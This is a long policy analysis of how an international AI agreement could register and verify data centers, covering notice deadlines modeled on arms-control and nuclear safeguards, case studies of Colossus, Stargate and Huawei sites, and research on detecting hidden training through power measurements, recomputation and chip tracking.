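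| Linked sites | South Hall, by a fiber link of 20 terabits a second | Possibly the cable route, but not its capacity |
| Plans for the next six months | No change | Only if the plans involve visible building work |

A state with good satellites could confirm that North Hall exists and estimate its power. Suppose that its analysts put the figure at 80 to 100 megawatts. If they believed the declared chip type, they would expect between 53,000 and 67,000 H100s, and the entry would look right. But the same building could run about 45,000 B200s at roughly 2 kilowatts each, which together would be as fast as 100,000 H100s. The type of chip therefore matters as much as the number, and a satellite can show neither. (How inspectors might confirm a chip inventory is a separate question, and so is how much of it an owner could safely disclose.)

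The declared use is harder still to check, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. As with New START's maintenance facilities, the owner would have an incentive to choose the label that brings fewer inspections, which here would mean declaring that the site only runs finished models. The parties could reduce this incentive by giving every site above the threshold the same basic inspection, whatever its declared use. Scher and colleagues would vary the inspections with the likelihood that a site is doing AI work, which saves effort but makes inspections depend more on the owner's description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* analyzes how to verify that work in an AI data center is not AI work.

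Unlike the other fields, the field for linked sites could be checked against a second entry in the register. South Hall's operator would have to report the same cable in that site's entry. If a different company ran South Hall, the two reports would be independent, and a link listed in only one of them would give the other state a specific reason to ask a question.

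## Does the speed of construction leave time for advance notice?

Building a new AI campus takes well over a year from clearing the land to running the first chips, so START I's 30 days' notice would fit easily. A company refitting an existing building can have chips running in about four months. At that speed, an inspection window as long as START I's can close after the first training run has started.

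### How long the sites took

Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its comparison of construction speeds counts from the first visible land clearing or building work. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still missing. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

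| Site | Kind | First works | First computing capacity | Days between | Size then | Size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Refitted Electrolux building | 24 April 2024 | 11 August 2024 | 109 | 25,000 | 276,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Refitted warehouse with additions | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 233 | 278,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | New campus | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 483 | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |
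| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | New campus | 8 October 2023 | 11 June 2025 | 612 | 19,000 | 81,000 |
| Stargate, Shackelford, Texas | New campus | 1 August 2025 | 1 January 2027 (expected) | 518 | 310,000 (expected) | None yet |

Colossus 1, called Colossus in the last section, is the best-known case. On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported, which implies a start on 3 May. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, repeated the figure and added that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first works to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site, and counts 131 days. The company's claim holds up fairly well, though both counts take their finish date from Musk.

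The claim about the expansion is more doubtful. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the company has said it doubled the cluster in roughly 92 more days, which would mean early December 2024. Epoch dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 chips. The dates may differ partly because one source counted installed chips and the other counted running chips.

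The same problem arises at Colossus 2. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI supply chain, as saying that 200 megawatts were "up and running" six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also reports that the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts by 8 September, but the gas turbines meant to power it were not fully connected. Epoch dates the first cluster to 19 October.

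At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The developer, Crusoe, began vertical construction on the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI counts from when the land was cleared, which adds about four months, and thinks only Building 1 was fully operational by then. Building 2 followed in December, and Epoch estimates that the last of the eight buildings began operating on 1 November 2026.

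Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese campus's time to its first building at 20 months, the longest interval in the table. It also estimates that a similar Huawei building in Wuhu took 550 days. Two sites are weak evidence that China builds more slowly, and chip supply may have delayed Huawei more than construction did. But both sites took much longer than the Memphis refits.

An owner with a suitable empty building can therefore save most of a year. START I treated old and new buildings alike, which worked for missile depots because stored missiles are inactive and a building needs little work before it can hold them.

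### START I's deadlines applied to Colossus

START I required notice 30 days before the first missile arrived and a declaration within five days after, and it let the other side inspect within 60 days of the declaration. The day numbers below show when each step would have fallen if the first rack of accelerators had counted as the first missile and xAI had used all the time allowed. They start from 3 May 2024, the date implied by Musk's 122 days.

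There are two columns because Musk announced the start twice. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* reports that he had already said on 22 July that the system was running. NVIDIA's 19 days could end on either date.

| Event | If training began on 2 September | If training began on 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for the advance notice | Day 73 (15 July) | Day 31 (3 June) |
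| First rack arrives | Day 103 (14 August) | Day 61 (3 July) |
| Last day for the declaration | Day 108 (19 August) | Day 66 (8 July) |
| Training begins | Day 122 (2 September) | Day 80 (22 July) |
| Inspection window closes, if it runs from the notice | Day 133 (13 September) | Day 91 (2 August) |
| Inspection window closes, if it runs from the declaration | Day 168 (18 October) | Day 126 (6 September) |

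The July date fits the other evidence better. Epoch estimates that Colossus had 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August, three days before the first rack would have arrived in the other column. Datatechvibe's *xAI's Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 32,000 chips on site in July, with only 8 megawatts of power available. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 8 megawatts would have run about 5,300 chips. Some of the rest may have run on gas generators that xAI brought in, or stood idle. "Training began" could therefore have meant a few thousand chips in July or 100,000 in September, so a treaty would have to specify which one counts.

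The last three rows are the same number of days apart in both columns. The inspection window closes 11 days after training begins if it runs from the notice, and 46 days after if it runs from a declaration sent on the last permitted day. By the estimate in the last section, 100,000 H100s need about 12 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Under the first rule, the window would have closed just before such a run could finish. Under the second, which START I prescribed, the full cluster could have completed three such runs and most of a fourth by then.

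Inspectors could still have reached Memphis well before training started in either column, because under START I a team could reach a site within about three days of announcing an inspection. But they would have found only some of the 100,000 chips, and if they had waited for all of them, training would already have been under way. START I's inspectors did not face this choice to the same degree, because they could return for a routine inspection and a missile they had missed would usually still be intact. A later inspection of a data center can find the chips that an earlier one missed, but it cannot undo training that has already been done.

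The same rules would have worked better at Abilene. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, so the advance notice would have been due in May, almost a year after land clearing began. A 60-day window from the declaration would have closed between early August and early September, depending on the day of the first delivery. Building 1 was not fully operating until 26 September, though some of its racks could have started running earlier.

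### How far out of date a declaration would be

A 122-day build would also fit between two of the six-monthly data updates that START I and New START required. If a company had started work on 2 March, the day after one update's reference date, it could have finished on 2 July. The next full update would have described facilities as of 1 September and could have arrived as late as 30 September, when the cluster would have been running for 90 days. The treaties relied on their five-day notifications to report changes between updates. A register based only on periodic reports, such as the 90-day updates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would lack this safeguard.

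Growth after opening adds to the error. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity had doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. The older *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the performance of leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. At these rates, the record would exceed an earlier declaration as follows:

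| Measure | Doubling time | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, since 2024 | 7 months | 10% | 35% | 81% |
| Computing performance, 2019–2025 | 9 months | 8% | 26% | 59% |
| Power capacity, since 2024 | 10 months | 7% | 23% | 52% |

The next update could arrive 30 days after the end of the six-month period, so the old figure could remain the latest available for seven months. At the current growth rate, computing capacity would double in that time. The fractional increase since the last figure is 2^(m/d) − 1, where m is the number of months elapsed and d is the doubling time in months.

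These growth rates are for the record, which has moved from site to site, while a single campus grows in jumps. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents on 1 March 2026 and 1,112,000 by 15 June. By then, a declaration dated 1 March would have given a quarter of the true figure, and the next one would not have been due for more than three months. Colossus 1, by contrast, was the same size at the end of the twelve months after July 2025 as at the start, with a dip in the autumn while xAI was replacing the cooling equipment, so six-month data would have been nearly adequate there.

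Requiring notification within five days of each change would solve most of this, but the parties would have to define what counts as a change. A missile base changed by one missile at a time. At Colossus 2, the owner added 556,000 H100-equivalents in the 70 days to 15 June, or about 8,000 a day. A notification for every delivery would have been useless to both sides. If the rule had required one whenever capacity rose 10% above the last reported figure, the owner would have sent seven in that period.

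Outside estimates are no substitute for notification. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, lists Colossus 2 with about 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's estimate was 1,246 megawatts. The owner may have switched on new equipment, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimate of equipment that was already there. A foreign government could face the same uncertainty, which a dated notification would resolve.

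### Which event should start the clock

The parties would have to choose an event early enough to be useful and definite enough for them to agree on its date. The lead times in the table below come from the sites above where possible. The false-alarm ratings are judgments based on those sites and on how developers work, because no cancellation rates are available for each stage.

| Trigger | Likely lead time before first computation | False alarms from cancelled or changed projects | Burden on builders |
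|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | About 7 months for a refit; 16 months or more for a campus | Many | Little paperwork, but early disclosure of plans |
| Grid application | Months to years; none if the site makes its own power | Many | Low, since the utility already has the documents |
| Permit | Often several months to a year or more; possibly much less for a refit | Some | Low, though rules differ by place |
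| Groundworks or start of refit | 4 to 8 months for a refit; 16 to 20 for a campus | Some | Low: one message |
| Power connection | From a few months to none | Few | Low |
| Chip delivery | 19 days at Colossus; about 3 months at Abilene | Very few | Low for the first delivery, high for every one |
| First large training run | None | None | Low, but discloses research plans |

Land purchase comes first, but it is weak evidence of what the owner will build. A developer may buy land before deciding whether to use it, or buy it through another company, in which case the land register would show an unfamiliar name. Applications for grid power are also weak evidence, because developers can apply in several places and build in only one.

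Another problem with using the grid is that a treaty that waited for a grid application or connection could have missed Colossus 2, one of the largest AI sites in the world. Cleanview reports that the site had no utility power and ran on an estimated 59 gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, with about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity in May 2026. A year earlier, the Memphis utility had studied options from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts, but xAI had not yet submitted a final request. Even at sites on the grid, the connection can come late. Abilene's first building started on an existing 200-megawatt substation while the campus's 1-gigawatt substation was unfinished.

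Permits are more informative. In Texas, a state filing listed 24 December 2025 as the expected completion date for four data hall spaces at Abilene. Epoch used the filing to date Building 2, and satellite images from before and after that date are consistent with it. But permits depend on local law. Epoch thinks that xAI may have put its turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval, and if an international deadline ran from a permit, builders would have another reason to choose a place that doesn't require one.

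The start of physical work is the best single trigger for an early notice. It comes before any chips are installed, and the other side can compare the reported date with satellite images. START I used the same trigger for missile silos. For a refit, the rule would have to cover the first work on power or cooling inside an existing building, which may leave little trace outside. The work would require a notice only if the planned site were large enough, for example with at least 15 megawatts of power, the amount that 10,000 H100s need.

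Some of these notices would still be wrong. At Horinger, contractors cleared land for three zones on the same day, but only two later received the kind of cooling that AI work requires. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Epoch now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user. An early notice would have correctly reported the building but named the wrong tenant. Some land had been cleared for a Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, where future data centers are now banned. A false alarm does little harm if the builder must send a second notice to cancel the first. Without that duty, the register would fill up with sites that do not exist, and a real omission would be harder to notice.

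Chip delivery is the better trigger for a second notice, but it comes too late to trigger the only one. By the time the chips arrive, the owner has committed a great deal of money and there is little doubt about the site's purpose. The first large training run comes later still, and no outsider can confirm its date.

### Nuclear safeguards and the dispute over Fordow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear facilities to weapons, has already had to make a similar deadline earlier. Under its older rule, a state normally had to supply design information for a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Like the START I rule for depots, this allowed a state to build the whole plant before reporting it.

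In 1992, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret nuclear program, the agency's board changed the rule. The new version, known as modified Code 3.1, required states to provide preliminary information as soon as they decided to build a facility or authorized its construction, and more detailed information as design and construction progressed. The change took effect for each state through its own arrangements with the agency.

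Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but told the IAEA in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. On 21 September 2009 it told the agency that it was building an enrichment plant, now called Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret. Iran said that construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and that it did not have to report the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It also argued that its parliament had never ratified the new rule. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend the agreed rule on its own and should have reported the plant when it decided to build it.

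Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow at the end of 2011, more than two years after reporting the plant. That would have met the old rule's deadline with well over a year to spare, but Iran missed the new rule's deadline by about two years, even by its own account of when construction started. The IAEA has the better legal argument, since a state could otherwise drop any inconvenient reporting duty just before it applied. But Iran was able to dispute the rule because it was in a subsidiary arrangement, which Iran could claim had a different status from the main agreement. The parties to an AI register could avoid that argument by putting the notification trigger in the treaty itself.

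For a fast refit, however, the old 180-day rule would have required notice before any construction began. If xAI's first rack arrived at Colossus on day 103, notice would have been due on day −77, or 16 February 2024. If the rack arrived on day 61, notice would have been due on day −119. An enrichment plant takes so long to build that 180 days before arrival is near the end of the project, whereas the whole Colossus project took less than 180 days. A rule that counts days before arrival therefore cannot suit both a refit and a campus unless the notice period is so long that some companies would have to give notice before choosing a building.

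A rule based on the decision to build avoids this, but the date of a decision is hard to prove. A company may approve a budget in January, sign an option on a warehouse in March and order chips in April. The parties could tie notice to one formal act, such as signing the main construction contract, but companies could then start work under smaller contracts. A deadline of five days after the first physical work would give less warning, but the date that work began is easier to check.

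### Staged notice and the alternatives

Staged notification combines an early, uncertain notice with a later, more exact one. Each message would need to contain only what the owner already knew, as under the modified IAEA rule. Applied to the two best-documented sites, with deadlines borrowed from START I, it would look like this:

| Message | Deadline | Colossus 1 | Abilene, Building 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
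| Location, planned power and expected opening date | 5 days after physical work begins | 29 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 |
| Type and number of chips expected | 30 days before the first chips arrive | 3 June or 15 July 2024 | May 2025 |
| Chips installed and start of operation | 5 days after operation begins | 27 July or 7 September 2024 | 1 October 2025 |

The first message would have given 84 days' warning of training at Colossus if training began in July, and 126 days' if it began in September. At Abilene, it would have come almost 16 months before Building 1 was fully operational. Even 84 days is enough to schedule satellite images and have inspectors ready.

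Builders would object that the first message discloses a project when it is most vulnerable. Landowners can raise their prices, competitors can bid for the same power, and opponents can organize. The trouble in Lordstown and local opposition to a Stargate site in Michigan make this a reasonable fear. Keeping the messages confidential between governments would reduce it. The objection is also weaker once a site has opened, at least for American companies that sell shares. In a filing for a share offering, SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, described the clusters at Colossus 2 by type of chip, number of chips and megawatts, which are most of the fields a register would require.

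Governments also object that they would be giving a rival a list of future sites, perhaps including military ones, before they could be sure the rival was doing the same. They could limit the risk by starting with commercial sites, but the register would then leave out some of the most sensitive sites.

Rolling forecasts would help the other side plan inspections across many sites. START I required an annual forecast of deployed weapons. If a party expected to end the year with more weapons of some type than it had forecast, it had to report the new figure at least 30 days before the change, according to the U.S. State Department's text of the Notification Protocol. AI site owners could similarly be required to give quarterly forecasts for the next year and correct them before exceeding them. Large errors would be common. For example, in the autumn of 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that xAI had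 secured the power to put more than a gigawatt into service at Colossus 2 that quarter, but Epoch's estimate for the following April was 490 megawatts. The forecasts should not be binding, because a state might mistake optimism for deception, and builders would be right to resist penalties for missing them.

Shorter update intervals are simpler but do not give advance notice. With monthly data, growth at the record site would cause an error of about 10 percent by the end of each interval instead of 81 percent, but the reports could still arrive after the chips were running. Owners of stable sites would complain about sending the same figures twelve times a year. Reporting only changes above a fixed percentage, with a full update every three or six months to catch mistakes, would give the same accuracy with fewer messages.

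The strictest remedy, which START I did not adopt, is to bar a site from operating until inspectors have visited. At an AI site, this would prevent any computing between the installation of the first rack and the first inspection, but waiting is expensive. Epoch estimates that Colossus had cost $5.3 billion when it reached 100,000 chips. If the owner spreads that over four years, each idle day costs about $3.6 million, and a 60-day wait would cost about $220 million. Limiting the wait to 10 days would reduce this to about $36 million and still give inspectors three times as long as START I's teams needed to reach a site.

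An inspection at the opening would also miss chips added later. Colossus 2 opened with 278,000 H100-equivalents and had four times as many eight months later. The bar on using chips before inspection would therefore have to apply to large expansions too, though it could be limited to the new chips so that the rest of the site kept working. At Abilene, which has eight buildings, this could have meant an inspection every few months.

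Governments would worry that a rival could delay their most important data centers by failing to send a team. The bar on running the chips should therefore expire automatically, as the right to a new facility inspection did under START I. An owner would then have to wait only if it refused to let inspectors in. A government that turned inspectors away from a new data center would have to leave its chips idle or run them in breach of the agreement, which the heat from the cooling equipment might reveal. This is an advantage over New START, under which Russia lost nothing at its own bases when it declared them all exempt from inspection in 2022.

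## Could a change of use or a closure be confirmed at an AI site?

Inspectors could confirm that a data hall is empty, or that its owner has put in new chips. They could not confirm by looking that a site has switched from training models to only serving users, because nothing in the building has to change. They would need measurements over time to confirm this, and researchers have so far tested most of the proposed methods only on a few chips or in simulations.

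### Four kinds of change

| Change | What physically changes | How long it takes | How the owner could reverse it | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training to serving users | Possibly nothing | Hours | Restart the training software | Nothing without instruments or records |
| From general computing to AI | Accelerator racks, a larger power supply and usually new cooling | Several months | Take out the accelerators | The racks; satellites may show the cooling |
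| From old accelerators to new ones | Racks, and sometimes cooling | Days for a rack, months for a large site | Reinstall the old chips, if the owner still has them | The type and serial number of each chip checked |
| New tenant or owner | Nothing | A day, once the contract is ready | Sign another contract | Only contracts, accounts and payments |

The easiest change for inspectors to check would be one from general computing to AI. But if the owner later reports a change back and removes only the accelerators, the power supply and cooling remain, so the owner can install new accelerators much faster than in an ordinary building.

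An operator can replace a site's accelerators without changing the outside of the site. Based on the power figures used earlier for North Hall, replacing H100s with B200s would raise a site's computing rate by about 70 percent without using more electricity. The operator would also have to move or dispose of the old chips.

A new tenant matters if the parties care who trains models, for example when a company from a third country rents the hall. Inspectors would have to rely on documents to identify the tenant, and these might not name the real user if it rents through another firm.

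The START treaties have no good parallel to the switch from training to serving, which is much easier to reverse. Replacing a bomber's severed wing would take a lot of work, and restoring even the disputed Trident tubes would have required a shipyard. An operator who stops a training run only has to load different software onto the same chips, and can reload the old software the same night. A completion notice for this kind of conversion would therefore mostly be a promise about future use, rather than a report of finished work as it was under New START.

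The two uses also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the attempts' scores to train it. Generating attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users. The parties would have to decide whether a site that only generates attempts counts as a training site, and whether a site that serves users may also make small adjustments to its models.

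### Network limits and power patterns

The proposal closest to cutting a bomber's wing is to limit the network. Training needs fast links among many more chips than serving does, so the owner could divide a hall into groups of chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, and a crew would need time to put the fast links back.

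*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful about some other network checks. It rates monitoring traffic inside a server as medium feasibility, but warns that both uses need fast communication there. It rates counting the chips in each job as low feasibility, because in an international setting the site effectively has one customer, who could split a large job into smaller ones. Network limits could also become outdated as training across smaller clusters improves, a trend that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes.

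Power measurements have had more testing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy on models not in its training data. They also disguised training in four ways, and tested each disguise on software that had learned only from the other three. The software caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An additional rule raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

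*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the opposite approach. Its software learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. On one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

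This approach suits a conversion notice. The owner would declare the new use, and inspectors would record it during their visit, much as New START's exhibitions showed inspectors the features of the first converted item. If the recording leaves out some legitimate work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the fault is obvious. But if the operator has tampered with the recording, the monitor can miss training without giving any warning. Inspectors could run a known training job as a test, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

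The experiment used a very small model on a single chip. At a site with 66,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean 7,500 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors would clearly have to combine signals or watch only a sample of the chips.

A meter on the site's main power supply avoids the need for thousands of probes. When many chips train one model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute observations. That would be about three false alarms a day, so they also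 tested a way of combining observations. This detected at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within a day, with about one false alarm per thousand days of observation. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data center. Kimpson and his colleagues also warn that the meter detects a regular cycle, not training itself. Legitimate bulk work, such as testing an AI model on thousands of questions, can have a similar cycle.

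### How much work a power meter could miss

A separate problem is how much hidden computing could fit within a site's normal energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, call this amount β and express it as a fraction of the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. If energy were the only constraint, it would be

β = h × (r₁ − r₀) / r꜀ + ΔE / (r꜀ × C).

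Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy one declared operation could plausibly need, and r꜀ is the least energy a hidden operation could need. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy for cooling and other overhead, and C is the machine's maximum number of operations in the period. For example, suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and needs between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation. If hidden operations need 0.5 units, the first term alone is 0.5, so hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity could pass as declared work that needed more energy. The hidden work is also limited to the time that the declared work leaves free.

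From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and his colleagues estimated a worst-case β of 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule they tested hid enough work to give a β of at least 0.41. β fell to 0.059 when the inspecting side could also re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions and the strictest of their other restrictions applied. A power meter alone therefore only weakly limits the amount of computing, though it may work well for identifying the type.

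### Re-running a sample, and reports from the chip

Sampled recomputation checks whether the declared work took place. The operator first seals its records so that it cannot change them later. The other side then chooses some of them at random and has a trusted facility repeat the calculations they describe.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test on a fine-tuning run, a short round of extra training, for a model with 7 billion parameters. The auditor drew ten points in the run after the records were sealed. The check repeated 34 steps in about 145 seconds but ended before covering all ten points. The original training took 363 seconds, but *ReplayAudit* does not claim a saving in computing from these times. A frontier run would be thousands of times larger.

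Serving is harder to repeat exactly, because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that allows for these differences and reliably detects a wrongly configured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces). A more sensitive version also compares the model's internal values and can detect small deviations from as little as one token.

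In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would supply the sealed records for a whole site. It would compute hashes, short codes that change if the data changes, for all data entering or leaving. An inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random picks would have a chance of 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent, of exposing at least one misreported record. The calculation is the same as for New START's warhead inspections, but the inspector can choose from millions of records instead of making ten visits a year.

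The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make the results of hidden work hard to get out of the site, but it would not stop the work. Guards or cameras would have to ensure that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

The remaining option is to use readings from the chips themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, their software recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but this fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised cases. A cloud company could use the method on its tenants now, but a foreign government could not rely on it without tamper-proof counters,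 because the site's owner controls the software that passes on the readings.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a processor to each accelerator to issue receipts for the data the accelerator handled and what it did with them. Some Nvidia chips already on sale have a simpler version of this, which runs a program in a protected area and certifies which program it is. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this does not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, which rules out large training runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such protection for the models it serves, though it estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if the law required this protection.

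| Method | Best evidence so far | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of chips | Based on how training worked in 2025 | Ordinary equipment; may become outdated |
| Current probe on each chip | Tests on one H200 | Laboratory |
| Power meter for the whole site | Simulations | Simple meter, but needs a trial at a real site |
| Sampled recomputation | Test on a 7-billion-parameter model | Prototype software |
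| Recording all traffic | Design | No device yet |
| Existing chip readings | Tests on nine chip types | Usable by cloud companies, not between rivals |
| Certified reports from the chip | Commercial products for limited uses | Probably years away for large training runs |

The methods work best together. Recomputation can show that the declared work took place, but it can't rule out other work. A power meter can put an upper bound on how much other work was done, but only if inspectors know how much energy the declared work needed.

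### A closed site's chips

An empty hall shows that the accelerators have left, but the closure changes little if they are running in another hall a week later. The New START parties could safely remove an empty missile depot from the database because the missiles had their own entries. An AI register would also need separate entries for chips, with each serial number listed until the owner could show that the chip no longer worked.

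A closing notice should therefore account for every chip in the last declaration as moved to another site, sold, exported, stored or destroyed. If an owner closes a site with 66,000 chips and accounts for 65,400, the other side can ask about the remaining 600. The record also has to track chips that go to sites too small to be registered. With a cutoff of 10,000 accelerators, seven buyers could split all 66,000, and none would have to declare a site.

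Old chips can still pose a risk. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system of discarded data center chips, costing about $60 each, that runs a language model with 70 billion parameters. The chips' slower links and higher failure rates make them poorly suited to training, but they can still run models for users. A scrap dealer's receipt is therefore weak evidence that chips were destroyed. A better rule would require the owner to destroy the processor itself, as New START specified which part of a missile to destroy. Inspectors would read a sample of the serial numbers before the destruction.

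Governments have made the most progress on exports, because the United States wants to keep advanced chips out of China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two leading AI supercomputers.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga and others introduced in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to check a chip's location, including audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" verification. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers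 away. This can help show which country a chip is in, but not which of two halls on the same industrial estate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro a week earlier with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

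In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had not endorsed the measure in November.

Even if it becomes law, the bill would provide only part of what a closure record needs. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers chips sent to or moved within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip moved from a closed site in Ohio to a new one in Texas. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement and could choose among the methods. Rehman objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect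 them and could move chips beforehand. This criticism is fair, and the remedy is short-notice visits like those START I allowed at closed sites.

### Chemical plants as a precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covered factories that could make chemical weapons but were also valuable for peaceful uses. States normally had to destroy the plants where they had made chemical weapons, but in "exceptional cases of compelling need" a state could ask to keep one for peaceful purposes. By 2014, states had converted 22 of the 96 plants they had declared.

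Part V of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets the conditions for converting a chemical weapons plant to civilian use. The owner must destroy the specialized equipment, and the converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary civilian plant. For ten years after the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) certifies the conversion, its inspectors may enter at any time, see all areas and take samples, and the state must report every year on what the plant does. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what monitoring should continue.

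Libya used this option for its former weapons plant at Rabta, which it wanted to turn into a medicine factory. Libya joined the treaty only in 2004, after the deadline for completing conversions had passed, so the members changed the rule to let late joiners convert plants. The case suggests that states will accept commercial reuse of a sensitive site if they can keep visiting it.

A data center that kept its accelerators and fast network would fail the treaty's main test, because it would be far easier to convert back than an ordinary building. Inspectors would also lack a useful source of evidence, since chemical production can leave residues that a laboratory can find later, but a chip that trained a model last week need not hold any trace of it. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on continuous monitoring than on return visits. The ten-year period also fits badly, since an owner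 may replace its chips several times in that period. A better rule would keep the right of access in place for as long as the site held enough accelerators to be on the register.

### A 100-megawatt site reported as converted

Suppose a company has trained models in a 100-megawatt hall with 66,000 H100s and reports that the hall will only run models for users from now on. The company will keep 60,000 of the chips there, send the other 6,000 to another declared site, and replace the fast links between groups of 500 chips with slow ones. The schedule below uses New START's deadlines but requires the owner to describe the conversion method in the first notice, so that the other side can object before work begins.

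| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −30 | Last day for the notice of intent, with the new use, the method and the serial numbers of the chips that will leave |
| −30 to 0 | The other side installs power meters and devices to record outside traffic |
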